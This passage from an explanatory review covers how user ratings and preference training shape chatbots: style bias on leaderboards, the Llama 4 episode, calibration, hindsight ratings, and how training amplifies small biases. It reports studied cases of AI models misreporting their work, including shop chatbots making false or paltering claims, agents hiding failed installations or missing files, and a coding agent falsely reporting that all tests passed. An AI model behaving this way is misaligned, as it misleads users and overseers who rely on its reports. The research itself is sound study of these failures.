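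These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, which made more mistakes than current ones. People still miss errors in more recent experiments. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants judged whether an AI system had correctly followed an instruction to place a puzzle piece. They accepted 78% of wrong moves after a generic message, 57% when the message described the move, and 36% when wrong moves came with a hedge. People who could see the board accepted 30%. More detail made people more skeptical here, probably because it gave them something to compare with the instruction.

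In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants rated faulty answers only 0.35 points less useful than correct ones, with average ratings of about 5.5. Participants who had first answered clarifying questions from the chatbot were more satisfied and felt less need to double-check the answers, although they didn't find them significantly more useful.

People notice some errors. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants had more confidence in a model's correct responses than in its incorrect ones. But three ways of displaying the model's uncertainty made no significant difference to that confidence.

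### Length and layout

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) kept the answer fixed and changed only the explanation. In the main experiment, 179 people saw answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o gave to exam or trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The explanations varied across three levels of certainty and three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

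Participants thought an answer was more likely to be correct when its explanation sounded surer. They also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the average participant would have assigned the higher probability to the right answer about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% by guessing. Participants were estimating accuracy, not rating answers, but people presumably give higher ratings to answers they think are more likely to be right.

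Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied readers who were better able to check the answers. The researchers gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers and judged 77% to be wordy. Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers to 56 questions with human ones and preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. They said they made these choices because the answers were thorough, polite and written like a textbook.

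But the 77% comes from only about 20 choices, and the programmers preferred the human answer in the other 65% of cases. They also rated the human answers more correct and more useful. Although all of them tested code from at least one answer, they missed 39% of incorrect answers, often when checking would have meant running code or reading long documentation. Polish didn't outweigh substance overall, but it seems to have made errors easier to miss when checking took effort.

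*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found a similar contrast between users with different levels of skill. Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of the chatbot's failures passed with no sign in the conversation that the user had noticed. The figure was 22.1% among highly fluent users, who push back and refine their requests more.

Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length only until answers became repetitive. *SocialArena* (2026) had annotators compare short role-played replies using detailed criteria and justify every choice. They chose the longer reply 51% of the time, so such guidelines and short answers may largely remove the advantage of length.

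Few experiments have tested how layout affects ratings. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers, each with one version in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. They chose markdown in 57% of their verdicts, which could easily be chance. Four of the five AI models that judged the same pairs chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. A company that replaces human raters with AI judges could therefore reward formatting more.

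### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Public leaderboards provide far more data on presentation. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" before the site reveals the models' names (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Chatbot Arena* that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters, so the votes carry information about substance.

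The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength β and predicts that

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the organization that then ran the site, introduced an adjusted version:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + … + γ₄*z*₄)

Each *z* measures the difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold passages or lists. For length, the calculation starts from (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B), so the gap between 20 and 40 words counts for much more than that between 500 and 520. The software finds the values of β and γ that best fit the votes. The adjusted β estimates how strong a model would be if every model wrote in the same style.

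Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold passages. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against an otherwise equal one. Several models also changed places in the ranking.

| Model | Rank before adjustment | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
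| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The site later added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though those answers may have differed in other ways. When Cheng and colleagues varied warmth experimentally, they found no significant effect on quality ratings.

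Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, on models as recent as GPT-5.3. After allowing for which model wrote each answer, the odds of winning were 11% higher for each extra standard deviation of bold type, 8% higher for length and 17% higher for vocabulary variety. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to only about 52.6%. But many models have such similar scores that the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 by at least ten places. On the arena's own live leaderboard, adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

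Zilinskas and colleagues found that the adjusted ranking agreed no better with tests that don't involve voters, though it should have if the adjustment removed only bias. The ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability, was 0.72 without adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation with all seven measures they used, though each drop could be due to chance. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models. Adjusting for style narrowed the spread of their ratings from 365 points to 208, but the correlation with progress on benchmarks barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72.

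The likely reason is that length and structure can be part of what makes an answer good. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that reasons through a problem step by step, which makes it longer and may also make it better. A regression on votes can't separate the effect of the extra length from the effect of the better reasoning, so the adjustment discounts useful explanation as well as padding. *compar:IA* (2026), the French arena's own account, also describes style bias as difficult to separate from genuine preference. Separating them would take an experiment that randomly changes the formatting of otherwise identical answers. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them in 2026.

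One of their results does fit the idea that readers rely on appearances when they have little other information. Extra bold type was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning in votes after a single exchange, and 3.1% higher odds after longer conversations. Voters may have learned more about the models during the longer conversations, although people who keep a conversation going may also differ from those who don't.

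A thumbs-up also depends on the user's standard, which can change. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. A fall in a chatbot's thumbs-up rate can therefore mean that its users expect more, even if its answers are as good as before.

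### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick (quoted in Willison, 2025). People could download only a different Maverick model. After users raised questions about the experimental version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental," LMArena published more than 2,000 votes involving it in April 2025. LMArena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

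The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer, and LMArena updated its own policies.

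Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said Llama 4's benchmark "results were fudged a little bit." He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

The episode shows that a developer can tune a model for votes and have it rank much higher than the version it releases. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from style, because the two versions may also have differed in the substance of their answers. But the experimental version fell in the rankings when Arena adjusted for formatting, emoji and tone, which suggests presentation accounted for part of its lead.

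Developers can also select for what voters like without training on votes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) summarizes research by Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies privately tested many variants on the leaderboard and published only the best one.

### When confidence deserves a higher rating

Higher ratings for confident answers are sometimes partly deserved. If a chatbot sounds sure when it is usually right and doubtful when it may be wrong, users can tell from its tone which answers to act on and which to check.

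A source is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers group answers by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share that are right|

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. Its calibration error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

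A useful tone needs both calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to express more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time and always claims to be 70% sure is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its tone which answers are wrong. Discrimination is usually measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

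On this measure, the internal probabilities of the models tested by Steyvers and colleagues scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities contained information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

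People can learn to use a chatbot's confidence to judge its answers when that confidence tracks accuracy. In another version of Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, the assistant sounded sure only when it was right. Players found out after each round whether they had chosen well, and they made the right choice 97% of the time. When the assistant gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, players made the right choice only 86% of the time in the remaining rounds, even though the assistant by then sounded sure only when it was right. Ordinary chatbot users seldom get such quick feedback.

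To find out whether ratings reward confidence too much, a company needs an independent judgment of which answers are right. Let *a*_c be the share of confident answers that are right, *a*_h the share of hedged answers that are right, and *v* the number of points by which people rate a right answer above a wrong one when they know which is which. If tone matters only as a sign of accuracy, confident answers deserve an advantage of

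*v*(*a*_c − *a*_h).

In Zhou and colleagues' tests of 2023 models on exam questions, 53% of confident answers and 32% of hedged ones were right. If a right answer deserved a rating 2 points higher than a wrong one, confident answers would deserve ratings 0.42 points higher on average than hedged ones. If users rated them 1 point higher, more than half of that difference would be bias.

The company should also look at wrong answers separately. A wrong answer with a hedge is better than the same answer without one, because the hedge gives the reader a reason to check. If users rate the confident version higher, they are rewarding the more harmful answer. This can happen even when users interpret tone as well as anyone could, since they don't know which answers are wrong.

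Experiments that change only the tone of an answer can't show on their own that readers are being unreasonable, because a sensible reader with nothing else to go on would also respond to tone. The experiments do show that readers can believe a model more without its answers getting better. If training rewards this, the model will sound confident more often when it is wrong, and its tone will become less informative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2023 research in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

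Better hedging also depends on how well a model can recognize its own mistakes. In the puzzle experiment, people accepted 50% of wrong moves when the hedges depended on the model's uncertainty, compared with 36% when the researchers put hedges on the wrong moves. Users also may not reward better hedging. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) notes that experts' edits to advice can add hedges that don't always make it seem better. To reward calibration, a company has to know which answers were right, and users often rate an answer before they know whether it was.

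## Ratings given before the outcome is known

Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy won't know whether the advice was good until the television arrives. A user who rates the answer straight away is rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and much of what they know about the televisions comes from that answer. A chatbot can therefore get a thumbs-up for recommending an unsuitable television if it makes the television sound suitable.

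In *RLHS* (short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training on such ratings. They compared chatbots trained on immediate ratings, given when the conversation ends, with chatbots trained on hindsight ratings, given after the rater sees what followed from the advice. A language model simulated the consequences, so raters didn't have to wait for real ones.

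### What users expect and what they get

Let *a* be what the user does after reading an answer, *x* the facts that decide how it turns out, and *U*(*a*, *x*) the resulting benefit to the user. After reading the answer, the user gives each possible *x* some probability *b*(*x*). Liang and colleagues call the benefit the user then expects the foresight value. In simplified form,

foresight value = Σ *b*(*x*)*U*(*a*, *x*).

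The hindsight value uses probabilities *P*(*x*) that don't depend on what the chatbot told the user:

hindsight value = Σ *P*(*x*)*U*(*a*, *x*).

These probabilities can come from a simulator, as long as its prompt leaves out the conversation.

An answer can change the hindsight value only by changing what the user does. It can change the foresight value in that way too, but also by changing *b*(*x*), the user's view of their prospects. The difference between the two values is

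Σ [*b*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)]*U*(*a*, *x*),

which is positive when the user is too optimistic about the option they chose. If immediate ratings follow the foresight value, training on them rewards false hope as well as good advice.

### A shop with hidden features

In the main setting, a customer asks a shop's chatbot about three products of one kind, such as televisions or laptops. Each product has a price and eight features. The chatbot's prompt lists every feature as present, absent or not specified. The customer can't see this list or, in some versions, the prices. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wants the cheapest product that meets it. The other two settings, restaurant recommendations and online courses, work the same way, with features such as a gluten-free menu or a certificate.

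Liang and colleagues used Meta's large language model Llama-3.1-70B to simulate customers. Each simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two stores, chose what to buy, and then picked the store with the more satisfactory service. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons per setting and used them to train smaller Llama models as shop assistants. For immediate ratings, the simulated customer compared the stores without learning anything about the outcome. For "partial hindsight," it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. For "oracle hindsight," it had all the relevant information.

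To check the simulated customers, the researchers gave ten of the scenarios to people, 30 per scenario. In all ten, the majority preferred the same store as the language model. The model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but a true agreement rate of 75% could also produce that result.

The researchers scored each outcome with a measure they call true utility:

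- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product is suitable

In one test case, the customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. Option A cost $1,860 and Option C cost $1,438, and both had 8K. Option B cost $1,010, but the chatbot's list didn't specify its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended C, and the customer bought that.

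If B is not an 8K set, C is the cheapest suitable television. Buying C then scores 1,438/1,438 = 1, buying A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77, and buying B scores −1. If B is an 8K set, buying B scores 1 and buying C scores 1,010/1,438 = 0.70.

Suppose B has a 30% chance of being an 8K set (a made-up figure). A customer who hears the truth buys C, which has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.91. A customer who hears the false claim and becomes 99% sure of it buys B and expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.98, but the actual expected value is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.40.

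| | Honest answer, buys C | False claim, buys B |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight value | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Hindsight value | 0.91 | −0.40 |

Ratings based on foresight favor the false claim, while ratings based on hindsight favor the honest answer by a wide margin. The formula probably understates the appeal of the false claim because it leaves out the pleasure of a bargain. A customer comparing the two stores would think one sells an 8K television for $428 less.

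### Satisfied customers with the wrong products

The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. Liang and colleagues trained it both by reinforcement learning with a reward model and by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a reward model. They rescaled the satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Average rating | Average true utility |
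|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings, reinforcement learning | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, reinforcement learning | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate ratings, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell to an average of −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their one requirement. A chatbot that talked everyone out of buying would have scored 0. The same pattern appeared in the restaurant and course settings with a different model, Llama-3-8B.

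The rating instructions reserved the top mark for clear, accurate and highly helpful information. The simulated customers gave that mark to most of the chatbot's conversations, though they couldn't check the accuracy. Telling raters to value accuracy evidently doesn't help much if the chatbot's answer is their only source of information.

Partial hindsight reversed the fall in utility, but 0.18 is still modest. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable because no product met the requirement in some scenarios, so the best possible score there was 0.

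In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues examined what the chatbots had learned to say. They took the cheapest product in each scenario and varied the information in the chatbot's prompt about the feature the customer wanted.

| What the prompt said about the feature | Chatbot said the product had it, before training | After training on immediate ratings |
|---|---|---|
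| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the chatbot gave the good news almost regardless of the facts. The researchers also asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and used its probabilities as a measure of what it represented as true. They conclude that it could still tell the cases apart from the product list, but that its statements to customers largely no longer depended on this information.

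The researchers estimated how much utility customers lost to each of several kinds of misleading language, and some kinds did more harm than outright falsehoods. After training, unsupported claims reduced utility by 0.53 points. Paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, reduced it by 0.89, up from 0.49 before training. For example, a chatbot might praise a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risk. A fact-checker who went through such an answer sentence by sentence might find no errors.

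### Human customers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, with half using each version. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

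| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received practically the same immediate ratings. A company that compared only these ratings in an A/B test would have judged the chatbots equally good, although one of them left most of its customers with regrets. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but had no detectable correlation with it for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings.

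Training on immediate ratings can teach a chatbot to make false claims only if those claims earn higher ratings than the truth. In the human study, they earned about the same. The evidence that they earn more comes from the simulated customers. The results may differ because each participant used only one chatbot, and so couldn't compare a false bargain in one shop with an honest price in another. Users who give a thumbs-up also rate an answer without comparing it with another.

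The participants also chose from prewritten questions and answers and didn't spend their own money. The study didn't include an untrained chatbot, so it can't show how much of the gap came from harm done by immediate ratings and how much from the benefit of hindsight.

### Failures the rater can't see

Some of the facts that determine whether an answer was good already exist when the user rates it, but the user can't see them. The chatbot may have misread a web page, or confirmed a booking that it failed to make, as happened in Williams and colleagues' simulated training. Lang, Foote and colleagues point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) that ChatGPT's users rate its answers without seeing the online material it consulted.

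The main example is an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. The user sees only a log. If the installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the assistant adds a short instruction that discards error messages. The log then contains nothing about the program, and the user has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it.

Suppose, with invented values, that a visible failure is worth −2 to the user, a skipped installation 0, and a hidden failure −3, because they will have to track it down later. If the user thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability *p*, they will value the log at −3*p*, which is better than −2 whenever *p* is below two thirds. Unless the user is that suspicious, training on their ratings teaches the assistant to hide its errors, even though hidden errors are worse for the user than visible ones.

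Lang and colleagues also prove a general result. For any way an assistant might behave, let the true value be the average benefit to the user and the apparent value the average benefit the user would infer from what they see. Then

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Training on ratings favors the behavior that looks best to the user. If that behavior looks better than the truly best behavior but is actually worse, the user must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they would the truly best behavior. The paper calls a greater overestimate "deceptive inflation." It calls a smaller underestimate "overjustification" when the behavior that produces it leaves the user worse off. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the user.

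If suspicious users take a silent log as a sign that the assistant did nothing, the assistant can get better ratings by filling the log with details they would rather not read. This is called overjustification. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Telling users to be more skeptical may therefore replace hidden errors with long accounts of the assistant's work.

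One possible remedy is to estimate what users believe when they see a given answer and correct the reward for those beliefs. In four small simulations where ordinary training had failed, this correction produced the best behavior in three. In the fourth, it failed even with perfect knowledge of users' beliefs, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to determine what the user wanted. The correction also requires knowing users' beliefs, which differ from person to person.

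The theorem doesn't show how large the problem is in practice. It also assumes that the user always interprets logs the same way. Real users may learn after a few bad surprises that silence is a bad sign, and a user who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly wouldn't be fooled on average.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Raters can also miss errors they have the information to find, if they don't have enough time to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes such errors harder to catch.

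The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The reward came from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes in one version and on people's verdicts on similar arguments in another. In the programming task, the model earned the reward if its program passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated the human judges, who in a pilot had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

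People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, Arena votes | Reading, verdicts on arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
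| Change in approval, in percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The judges spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they weren't being careless. After training, the reading model's wrong answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

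Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model wasn't given the stories at all. Because the chatbot usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, writing persuasively was almost the only way to raise the reward.

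Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Arena votes, this time using the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

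Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. This is a fair defense of limiting what the reward model is shown, since users also ask for summaries of reports they haven't read. It is a weaker defense of shortening the text given to the chatbot, because a real chatbot usually has the full report and can win approval by answering correctly. The experiment is reasonable evidence of what training can do when neither the chatbot nor the rater can find the truth, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces chatbots that mislead people. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than annotators, has produced misleading behavior in real products.

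More recent models also conceal failures, even when no experimenter has trained them to. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks they couldn't complete as instructed because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The user would see only the final report. When the models couldn't open the file they needed, the share of reports that didn't mention the failure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. Some models wrote a file themselves and presented it as the one the user had asked them to download. Instructions against this behavior reduced it only slightly.

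In *DecepEval* (2026), a coding agent under pressure designed to induce deception correctly identified a defect in its work, then reported that it had finished and that all tests had passed. Neither experiment shows that user ratings caused the behavior, since many kinds of training shape these models. But a user who believes such a report has good reason to click thumbs-up, and if the company trains on that rating, it rewards the model for hiding the defect.

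### Waiting for the outcome

Hindsight ratings address the right problem, and there is some evidence that users change their minds about advice when it goes wrong. For example, thumbs-up rates were low when Claude's users seemed to regret what they had done. How well the method would work outside a simulated shop depends on where the outcomes come from.

A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. In the television example, C remains the better recommendation unless the simulator gives B more than an 87% chance of having 8K. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the much smaller model they were training, true utility after reinforcement learning fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. A chatbot also can't improve its score by misleading the user about the simulated facts, because its claims don't affect them. But it can learn to steer people towards whatever the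 simulator overrates. For example, if the simulator overestimates how often new businesses succeed, the chatbot will learn to encourage people to start them.

The shop was also easy to simulate because a list of features determined whether a purchase had worked out. No such list exists for someone deciding whether to confront their brother, so the simulator would have to predict what the user does with the advice and how other people react. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study, found that tests with simulated users couldn't predict when chatbots would fail with real ones. This was partly because the chatbots' answers changed dramatically with small differences in how people described their symptoms.

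Companies could instead ask users later how things went. A week is enough to judge a television, but Liang and colleagues' own analysis shows how long the wait can be for other decisions. If each period counts for γ times as much as the one before, a rating given after *N* periods can miss up to γ^(*N*+1) of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice. With a γ of 0.97 per year, a rating of pension advice after one year could miss 94% of the difference. A rating after 20 years, when the company would have long since retired the model, could still miss 53%.

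Users may also be unable to tell whether the advice caused what followed. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, but it didn't improve their well-being. The researchers could establish this because they assigned people to groups at random. A single user who feels better a month later can't know whether they would have felt better anyway, and may credit the chatbot with an ordinary recovery.

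Late ratings would probably be even rarer than immediate ones, and the users who return weeks later to give them may be mostly those who are delighted or furious. A company could reduce this problem by choosing conversations at random and paying the users to report back, but that would cost far more than collecting clicks.

Users never discover some errors. In the human study, participants who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would not have received a lower rating for it.

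Liang and colleagues report a case in which partial hindsight failed because the customer never discovered the error. The customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only A was suitable, and the customer bought it. It did have adjustable racks, so the customer had no reason to complain. Only a rater who also knew about option B could have marked the chatbot down for the extra $180.

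## How training enlarges a small bias in ratings

Most of the effects described so far are modest. Taking users' side in their quarrels, for instance, raised ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale. But training on ratings can enlarge such a preference, because it makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more common, and the longer or harder a developer trains, the further the model moves. Shapira and colleagues, who conjectured that people favor agreement more when rating answers to their own prompts, also worked out how far a small bias can shift a model.

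### The weight that training gives each answer

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. The starting model, meaning the model before the developer trains it on ratings, gives every possible answer some probability. Training then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number β is the optimization pressure and has nothing to do with the β of the leaderboard formula. When β is large, moving away from the starting model costs little. The best possible solution is

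trained probability = starting probability × exp(β*r*) / *Z*,

where *r* is the answer's reward and *Z* is the average of exp(β*r*) over the starting model's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer's reward is a point higher than another's, training multiplies its relative probability by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 4.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) gives the same formula in the more common notation, where β is the reciprocal. It adds that DPO, which needs no separate reward model, aims at the same solution if the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences.

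Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let *w* = exp(β*r*) be the answer's weight. The starting model agrees at the rate E[*A*], where E means the average over its answers. The trained model agrees at the rate E[*Aw*]/E[*w*]. Since *Z* = E[*w*], subtracting one from the other gives

change in agreement = (E[*Aw*] − E[*A*]E[*w*]) / *Z* = Cov(*A*, *w*) / *Z*.

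Because *Z* is always positive, agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. The same equation holds for any other measurable feature of an answer, such as its length or how certain it sounds.

Because *A* has only two values, the result also has a simpler form. If *m*₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and *m*₀ that of the correcting ones, then

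odds of agreement after training = odds before × *m*₁/*m*₀.

Under weak pressure, exp(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, and the change in agreement is approximately

β × *p*(1 − *p*) × reward gap,

where *p* is the starting rate of agreement and the reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. A positive gap is therefore enough to make agreement more common, provided the pressure is weak enough.

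### From annotators' choices to a reward gap

Most reward models learn from annotators who choose between two answers to the same prompt. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the rewards of two answers in place of the strengths of two chatbots. If annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 0 in a share *P* of comparisons, the rewards that fit their choices satisfy

*r*₁ − *r*₀ = ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)).

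The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing answer 1. Shapira and colleagues average it over all pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. They prove that if a Bradley–Terry model can fit the annotators' preferences exactly, this average equals the reward gap.

Real preferences rarely fit exactly, so they also prove a looser result:

reward gap ≥ average log-odds − ε/(δ(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the choices, and all actual and predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every such pair, and the reward model's predictions stay between 20% and 80%. The gap must then be positive if the predictions are off by less than about 8 percentage points on average. Both proofs assume unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to assign any score to any answer.

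The bias is toward whatever the user believes, not toward one side of a debate, so a developer can't remove it by collecting equal numbers of prompts from people on each side.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of the bias in three public collections of human choices. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user. The table's third column excludes pairs in which both answers agreed equally. The last column covers only false claims about moral or personal matters and gives the share of pairs in which people chose the answer that agreed more, minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less.

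| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer won | Margin on false moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | visitors to the site | 59% | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers acting as users | 59% | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | 52% | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with true claims, where agreeing is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's general preference for agreement is weak and depends on whom developers ask and how they ask. But a margin of 23.4 points means Arena visitors chose the more agreeable answer in at least 62% of the pairs that differed. Some of these answers may have won for other reasons, such as being clearer.

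### From 30% to 76%

Suppose a starting model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers, and annotators prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of pairs. The reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers is then ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. For simplicity, let every agreeing answer have a reward of 0.5 and every correcting answer a reward of 0.

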